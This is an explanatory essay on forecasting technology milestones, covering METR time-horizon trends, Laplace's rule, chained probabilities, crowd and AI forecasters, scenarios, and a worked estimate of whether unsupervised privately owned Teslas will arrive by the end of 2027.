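The time horizon is the length of drive that the car has an even chance of completing, which is shorter than this average. If the risk of a disengagement is constant, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/k), where k is the average time between disengagements. Setting this chance to one half gives t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so the version in the example has a time horizon of about 2.1 hours. Multiplying every version's average by ln 2 doesn't change the doubling time.

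This method produced METR's 20-month doubling time. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would take about 17 years. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR now reports for software, it would take three years.

To turn this into a date for safe driving, we also need to know how many disengagements would have ended in a crash. Suppose Tesla's system averaged about 500 miles between disengagements and had to match the human rate of one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

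| Disengagements that would have ended in a crash | Improvement needed | Years at 20 months per doubling | Date, counting from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000-fold | 16.6 | Early 2042 |
| One in 10 | 100-fold | 11.1 | Mid-2036 |
| One in 100 | 10-fold | 5.5 | Early 2031 |

The date can therefore shift by more than a decade depending on what share of takeovers are harmless, which is unknown. The table also assumes that this share stays the same as the software improves, but engineers might fix the dangerous failures first.

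METR notes that the volunteers who supply the data may use the system only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make it look better than it is. If they try harder routes as they come to trust it, the data could also understate its improvement. Ten doublings is also a very long extrapolation, since even five years of data would contain only three doublings at 0.6 a year.

Testing the trend with newer data would be fairly easy. If it continued, Tesla's customers should be able to drive about 1.8 times as far between disengagements in December 2026 as in July 2025. By the end of 2027, when Musk expects the software to work everywhere on Earth without supervision, they would be able to drive a little under three times as far. For him to be right, the July 2025 software must already have been fairly close to good enough, or progress must have become much faster.

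Tesla can start driverless service sooner by limiting where the cars drive, as it has done with its robotaxis. A trend fitted to customers' cars across the country can't be used to predict that decision or what other companies will do. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not include it, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Someone who treated Tesla's trend as the trend for all self-driving cars would have predicted that driverless taxis would arrive years later than Waymo actually launched them.

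### How the choice of test, threshold and period can mislead

A test becomes less useful as systems approach its maximum score. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it too becomes unreliable when models can do nearly all the tasks. The larger task collection METR introduced in January had only 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that even this collection was nearly saturated. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) suggested that METR's famous time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was describing any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

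Near the limit of what the tasks can measure, small choices can change the estimated time horizon a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks but just over seven hours on only the private ones. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real results, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

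Forecasters and their critics can also choose whichever threshold supports their case after seeing the results. Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to do "a day's work" by the spring of 2026. If that meant eight hours at 50% success, the prediction came true in February, according to METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. At 80% success, the best result was only 3.1 hours in May, and at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would not have reached eight hours until about October.

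The fitted period matters just as much. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. To see the effect on a forecast, one can extend each of METR's January rates for one year from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 with an estimated time horizon of 5.3 hours.

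| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 90 hours |

The November result was up to 27 hours, between the first two forecasts. Even allowing for the harder tasks, the fastest trend looks like a poor basis for forecasting.

There was a sensible argument for starting the trend in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out that year. Epoch AI also warned that skills that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. A known change in how developers train AI is a better reason for choosing a starting date than getting a straighter line on the chart, but a later start leaves fewer models for estimating the new rate. Forecasters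 can allow for this by giving some weight to both the long trend and the recent one.

### Costa's audit of the evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) concluded that the public data couldn't support the forecast of AI milestones he had planned. He collected records on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, of which 27 were closed and 35 had weights that anyone can download.

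He wanted to relate the computing power used to train a system to its time horizon, but only seven systems had both figures. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate the training compute of 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample, including all those from 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon from METR. The missing data are therefore mostly for the newest leading models, which matter most to a forecaster.

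The evidence also depends heavily on one organization. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's records. If its tasks favor a certain kind of model, many of those results will share that bias, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent tests would be. However, Costa selected the systems himself, so the 73% figure doesn't describe all AI research.

He compared METR's old and revised tasks across seven systems with results on both, and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time for models since 2023, 165 days, by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's January figure of 131. For models since 2024, the same calculation reduces 109 days to 90, compared with METR's 89. The change of tasks can therefore explain nearly all of the apparent speed-up.

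Seven systems aren't enough to measure this effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the revised tasks may have stretched the scale by as little as 2% or as much as 39%. Costa calculates that detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. METR could make future revisions easier to interpret by testing more old models on the new tasks, though developers have withdrawn some of those models.

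Costa still considers dated forecasts possible. He asks forecasters to name the exact target, the version of the test, and the tools and computing budget the AI may use. He also asks them to explain how they connected different versions of the test, which results depend on the same source, and how they will check the forecast later. For the month-long tasks above, this would mean specifying METR's November 2026 tasks and saying what happens if METR replaces them before the end of 2027. Otherwise, another revision could move the date by months without any change in what AI can do.

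## What can a forecaster use when no trend leads to the milestone?

A trend gives a date only if forecasters can measure how far away the milestone is. They can't do that for many of the events people ask about, such as a regulator granting a permit or a company letting its customers use a feature. For these events, they have to use cruder methods. They can count past failures, split the milestone into conditions, combine many people's judgements or write scenarios. Each method can be badly wrong, so it helps to try several and see whether they roughly agree.

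### Hazard rates and Laplace's rule

For a milestone, the hazard rate is the chance that it arrives in the next period if it hasn't already. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple way to estimate such a chance from very little information. After n trials with s successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, after ten yearly failures in a row, the chance of success in the eleventh year is 1/12, or about 8%. The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, and that before the first trial every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely. It also gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years after n failures, which is m / (n + m + 1). After ten failures, the chance of success within the next 11 years is therefore 50%.

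After Google started its self-driving project, ten full years, from 2010 to 2019, passed without a driverless ride for the general public. The rule therefore gives an 8% chance for 2020, the year Waymo began offering such rides. That alone doesn't discredit the rule, since events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in 12. But a forecaster in 2019 also knew that Waymo was running a commercial service near Phoenix with safety drivers, and the rule doesn't use that information.

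Because of the same weakness, the rule would have failed to predict Olympiad gold. In 2019 researchers announced a "grand challenge" to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Counting the five contests from 2020 to 2024 as failures gives a 14% chance for 2025. Counting all 65 contests from 1959 to 2024 gives 1.5%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the forecasts would have had Brier scores of 0.73 and 0.97.

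In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. Laplace's rule counts that near miss as one more failure, so it lowers the estimated chance of gold the next year from 17% to 14%, even though the score is a reason to raise it.

The starting date can matter more than the near misses. After the 2022 contest, the rule gave a 43% chance of gold by 2025 if the count started in 2020, but 4.5% if it started in 1959. The first figure is much better than the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. A sensible starting date is the first year somebody seriously tried, but people can disagree about when that was.

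### Multiplying conditions

A driverless service has to meet several conditions. The software must be able to drive, the company needs evidence that it is safe, regulators must permit it, and the company has to roll it out. The chance of meeting all four is

P(ability) × P(proof, given ability) × P(permission, given both) × P(rollout, given all three)

This is exactly right if the forecaster estimates each chance assuming the company has met the earlier conditions. It also helps two people find out what they disagree about.

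The usual mistake is to estimate each condition separately and multiply the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a project is healthy, in which case each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of being met, and a 50% chance that it is in trouble, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each condition then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying them gives 0.6^4, or 13%. The true chance of meeting all four is 0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.3^4, or 33%. It is higher because meeting the first condition is a sign that the project is healthy, which makes the later ones more likely.

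Longer chains make the error worse. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten conditions gets a 35% chance that all of them hold, and splitting the same project into 20 conditions at 90% each gives 12%. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and got about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. One upset is weak evidence, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

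A chain can also include a condition that turns out to be unnecessary, as freeway driving did for Waymo's first taxis.

### Testing Perrone's model

Perrone also divides the problem into conditions, but he adds up the years each one takes instead of multiplying probabilities. In his model, 70% of the reliability work overlaps with the wait for faster computers, and the remaining stages follow one after another. These are his figures for broad adoption of robotaxis.

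| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Faster computers (21.0) or the first 70% of reliability work (35.6), whichever takes longer | 35.6 |
| The other 30% of reliability work | 15.3 |
| A final test without failures | 0.8 |
| Production and approval | 5.0 |
| Total, counting from 2024 | 56.7 |

The total puts broad adoption in 2081. The model gives 2051 for an earlier stage, in which robotaxis earn revenue with little or no remote help, and 2138 for trucks.

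Waymo was already charging for driverless rides when Perrone published these dates. He placed its service closer to the pilot stage because it relied on remote staff and operated only in limited areas. Waymo's service therefore doesn't contradict his 2051 forecast, but the forecast doesn't help someone who wants to know when they can pay for a ride in a driverless taxi.

The dates also depend heavily on β, the assumed rate at which testing improves reliability. Perrone uses 0.4 here, which puts broad adoption of robotaxis in 2081. Using 0.5 would move that date to 2051, while using 0.3 would make the reliability work take about 195,000 years.

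The estimate for faster computers is just as sensitive to its assumptions. In the model, each additional moving object that the car has to consider doubles the computing power needed, and the model assumes 55 objects. With 45, the computers that cars had in 2024 would be fast enough, and the 21-year wait would disappear. Combining that change with a β of 0.5 moves the date to 2030.

Adding stages end to end biases a forecast in much the same way as a long chain of probabilities, because every extra stage makes the date later. But a company can build cars and apply for permits while it improves the software, and it can open one neighbourhood at a time. Perrone allows for some overlap and concedes that his trucking result may mean the model is too conservative.

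### Combining judgements

Averaging many forecasts, or taking their median, works because some people guess too high and others too low. It works much less well when everyone makes the same mistake. If k forecasts have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging them is about as accurate as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent forecasts. For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.2, that is about 3.6 independent forecasts.

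Forecasters seem to share a habit of placing human-level AI about two decades away. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates were similar to those given by non-experts and to those in earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

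If people always say "about 20 years", the slip rate is 1, and asking more people doesn't help. But this habit doesn't explain recent changes in forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wait fell from 38 years to 24. The researchers were evidently responding to something else, though the new wait happens to fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range.

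Prediction markets combine judgements by letting people bet. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents suggests a chance of about 5%. Reading the price this way assumes that well-informed traders have enough money and incentive to correct a wrong price. Suppose the true chance is 1% and the contract ends in 13 months. A trader can bet against the event by paying 95 cents for a contract that will almost certainly pay $1, for an expected gain of about 4%. A savings account might pay as much, so the price could stay at 5 cents. Market prices can also be too low. In May 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 4% chance to a FrontierMath score that AI reached four months later.

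### AI forecasters

Asking several AI models looks like an easy way to get a crowd of forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' answers to 568 resolved Metaculus questions with those of the site's human forecasters. The last column leaves out 154 questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence, because that suggests they had seen the answers in training.

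| Forecaster | Brier score, all questions | Brier score, without likely leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |

Without the likely leaks, two of the models did barely better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. All three tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. These scores are weak evidence about how well current models forecast, because the three models are old and far weaker than those available in December 2026. They also received only the question and its background, while the Metaculus forecasters could follow the news.

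The correlation between the models' errors may be the more lasting problem. It averaged 0.77, so the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the usual correlation for people at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but asking a second model adds less than asking a second person.

If people start copying AI, human crowds could lose their variety too. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign of it, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

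High scores for AI forecasters also need checking. Researchers often test models on past events to avoid waiting for new ones, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak. One example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that has the test date, 2025, can infer that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published test set were trivial for similar reasons.

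A model can also find human forecasts online and repeat them. It may then match the crowd without any forecasting skill, and a forecaster who averages its answer with the crowd's counts the same opinion twice.

### Scenarios with signposts

A scenario describes one way that events might develop. Scenarios are mainly useful for preparing for several possible futures when people can't agree on how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI in this way, and choosing in advance which events would make planners reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system completing a weeks-long software project without help.

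That is a good signpost because people can observe it, but it still needs a stated success rate, as time horizons do.

Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cars in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*. They reviewed 28 sources and interviewed seven experts, then wrote three scenarios for the European Union and Britain.

| | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
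|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 reaches 1% of new cars | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Level 5 reaches 1% of new cars | After 2050 | 2045 | 2035 |
| Laws | Differ between countries | Keep pace with the technology | Favour automated cars, with subsidies |
| Buyers | Distrust the cars | Gain trust from Level 3 | Accept them as safety improves |

The scenarios are easy to understand, but they have no probabilities. In all three, investment, laws and public trust either all go well or all go badly. Europe could easily get excellent software and fragmented laws, but none of the scenarios covers that combination. The baseline is also optimistic, because it has Level 5 on the market by 2045, while five of the seven experts thought it would still be unavailable in 2050.

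The study's smooth sales curves could make readers too confident in its dates. Duboz and colleagues used a standard model of how new products spread, but they adjusted it to pass through sales shares they had already chosen. The curves therefore provide no separate evidence for those shares.

### The Tesla question for 2027

For example, a forecaster can use all four methods to estimate the chance that privately owned Teslas will drive unsupervised outside company-set zones in a US state by the end of 2027.

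Tesla has started to offer the Cybercab to selected private buyers. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, reports that owners can use it only in areas Tesla approves, and that Tesla can change the boundaries. Ha, in *Tesla opens Cybercab pre-orders ‘for personal use,’ with geo restrictions*, reports that buyers must collect the car in one of a few Texas cities, and Elluswamy says it will drive in the same areas as the robotaxis. Tesla expects to deliver the first cars in December 2026, so a few private Teslas could be driving themselves inside these zones within weeks, and a loosely worded forecasting question might count them toward the milestone.

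The question resolves Yes if all of these are true at some moment before the end of December 31, 2027:

1. At least 100 customers in one US state can use the feature in cars that they own or lease. Tesla employees don't count.
2. Nobody in the car, following it or at remote controls is responsible for taking over. Remote staff may give the car advice.
3. Customers can send the car anywhere that the state's public roads lead. A boundary set by Tesla that leaves out part of the state means No, but one that follows the state line is acceptable. The car may refuse trips in bad weather or avoid roadworks.
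4. Tesla's published terms and two independent news reports confirm the first three points.

Any Tesla model counts, even if Tesla excludes some of its cars. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) notes that Musk has ruled out unsupervised driving for cars with the older Hardware 3 computer. Musk is 99% confident that the software will work everywhere in 2027, but this question could still resolve No even if he is right about the software.

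### An estimate from each method

To use Laplace's rule, the forecaster first has to choose a starting date. Tesla has sold customers the promise of self-driving cars since 2016 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Counting each year from 2017 to 2026 as a failure gives ten failures and an 8% chance that the milestone arrives in 2027. Starting in January 2026, when Tesla reportedly began removing the operators from its robotaxis, leaves one failure and gives a 33% chance. The longer count seems fairer, because Tesla was trying throughout.

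The second method needs a probability for each condition. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements, and each assumes that Tesla has met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software can handle a whole state's roads | 25% | Robotaxis mostly keep to slow routes in small zones |
| Tesla has enough evidence to remove supervision | 50% | It has little unsupervised driving from outside those zones |
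| A state permits it | 80% | Texas and Florida already have Tesla's driverless taxis |
| Tesla offers it to 100 customers in time | 40% | Its current plan keeps owners' cars inside the zones |

The product is 4%. It rises to 9% if every input is ten percentage points higher and falls to 1% if every input is ten points lower. Tesla's measured trend in disengagements is rough, but it also looks too slow to justify a much higher figure for the first condition.

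The safety evidence has improved. Tesla reports that its robotaxi service caused no injuries between January 22 and October 18, 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Lambert puts the service's unsupervised miles at nearly 2 million by October. If no crash in those miles had injured anyone, the 3/n rule would put the rate of injury crashes below about 1.5 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. But Tesla seems to count only injuries that its service caused, while the human figure includes crashes regardless of fault, and the miles come from areas that Tesla chose.

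Sina Auto gives a much larger total of 10 million driverless miles by December. To add 8 million in about six weeks, a fleet of 500 cars would need to average more than 350 miles per car every day. That total probably includes other driving, such as trips with a safety operator, so using it in the calculation would be risky.

Permission is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how governments will treat driverless cars that individuals own. Muller adds that it is unclear how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash. Rhein-Zeitung reports that US rules generally require a brake pedal, which the Cybercab lacks, and that Tesla certified the car itself without asking for the exemption that would have limited it to 2,500 vehicles. Federal regulators opened an inquiry into that certification in September, according to Daily Sabah's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'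 for $29,990*. The inquiry matters less here because a Model Y has pedals and would count too.

Tesla may also have practical reasons to keep its zones. At the December shareholder meeting, Musk said the company was selling the Cybercab cautiously because it still needed software to help owners recover a stuck car, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). A car without a steering wheel is harder to rescue on a remote road than in central Austin.

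A forecaster can draw on combined judgement by asking other people or looking up a market price. The median of people's answers is useful because one extreme answer can shift the mean much more. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 20%. The median is 4% and the mean is about 7%. If a sixth person says 99%, the mean rises to about 22%, but the median rises only to 5.5%.

The scenarios also need illustrative probabilities.

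| Scenario for the end of 2027 | Chance of scenario | Chance of Yes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla still hasn't opened unsupervised driving to ordinary owners' cars | 45% | 0% |
| Owners' cars drive themselves, and the zones grow slowly | 45% | 2% |
| The zones grow quickly and include highways | 10% | 25% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.45 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 3.4%, or about 3%.

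### Combining the estimates and allowing for a jump

The estimates are 8%, 4%, 4% and 3%. Their median is 4%, with or without the invented panel. Their close agreement isn't strong evidence, because the same judgements about Tesla's zones influenced both the conditions and the scenarios.

None of these figures explicitly includes the chance of a sudden improvement in the software. The chess record suggested about a 3% chance each year of a jump worth four years of progress. If such a jump would raise the chance of Yes to 30%, another illustrative judgement, the overall chance becomes 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 4%, or about 4.8%. If the chance of a jump were 15% a year, the highest rate consistent with the chess record, the overall chance would be about 8%.

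A reasonable forecast is therefore 5%. Its Brier score will be 0.0025 if the question resolves No and 0.90 if it resolves Yes.

### Which news should change the forecast?

The size of an update depends on how much more likely the news is if the question will resolve Yes than if it will resolve No. For example, Tesla plans to let owners' cars drive unsupervised inside its zones by the end of June 2027. Suppose it has an 80% chance of meeting that deadline if the question will resolve Yes, but only 40% if it will resolve No. Meeting the deadline would then double the odds from 5:95 to 10:95, and the forecast would rise from 5% to about 10%. Missing it would be three times as likely if the question will resolve No (60% against 20%), so the odds would fall to a third and the forecast to about 2%.

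The possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. With these inputs, Tesla has a 42% chance of meeting the deadline, which would raise the forecast to 9.5%, and a 58% chance of missing it, which would lower the forecast to 1.7%. The weighted average is the original 5%. A forecaster who expects the news to raise her forecast on average should raise it now.

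The multipliers in this table are illustrative too, and each one applies to the 5% forecast on its own.

| News | Change in the odds | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis begin regular highway service by spring 2027 | × 1.5 | 7% |
| Owners' cars drive unsupervised inside the zones by June 30 | × 2 | 10% |
| Tesla accepts liability for owners' unsupervised trips across a whole state | × 4 | 17% |
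| Tesla opens a robotaxi zone that covers a whole state | × 8 | 30% |
| Federal regulators reject the Cybercab's certification | × 0.8 | 4% |
| Tesla misses the June deadline | × 1/3 | 2% |
| A serious crash leads Texas to suspend unsupervised Teslas | × 0.2 | 1% |

Musk has said that highway service is "coming soon", according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*, but only the service itself should count as evidence. He has missed so many announced dates that another announcement would hardly change the odds.

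A forecaster shouldn't simply combine the multipliers when two pieces of news have the same cause. For instance, a statewide zone would have to include highways, so a forecaster who has already raised the odds because of highway service should raise them by less than a factor of eight when that zone opens.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without a launch. If the chance were spread evenly over the 13 months, about 1% would remain by October 1, 2027. A company racing to meet a deadline is more likely to launch near the end of the year, so 2% would be reasonable then if Tesla were still making progress.
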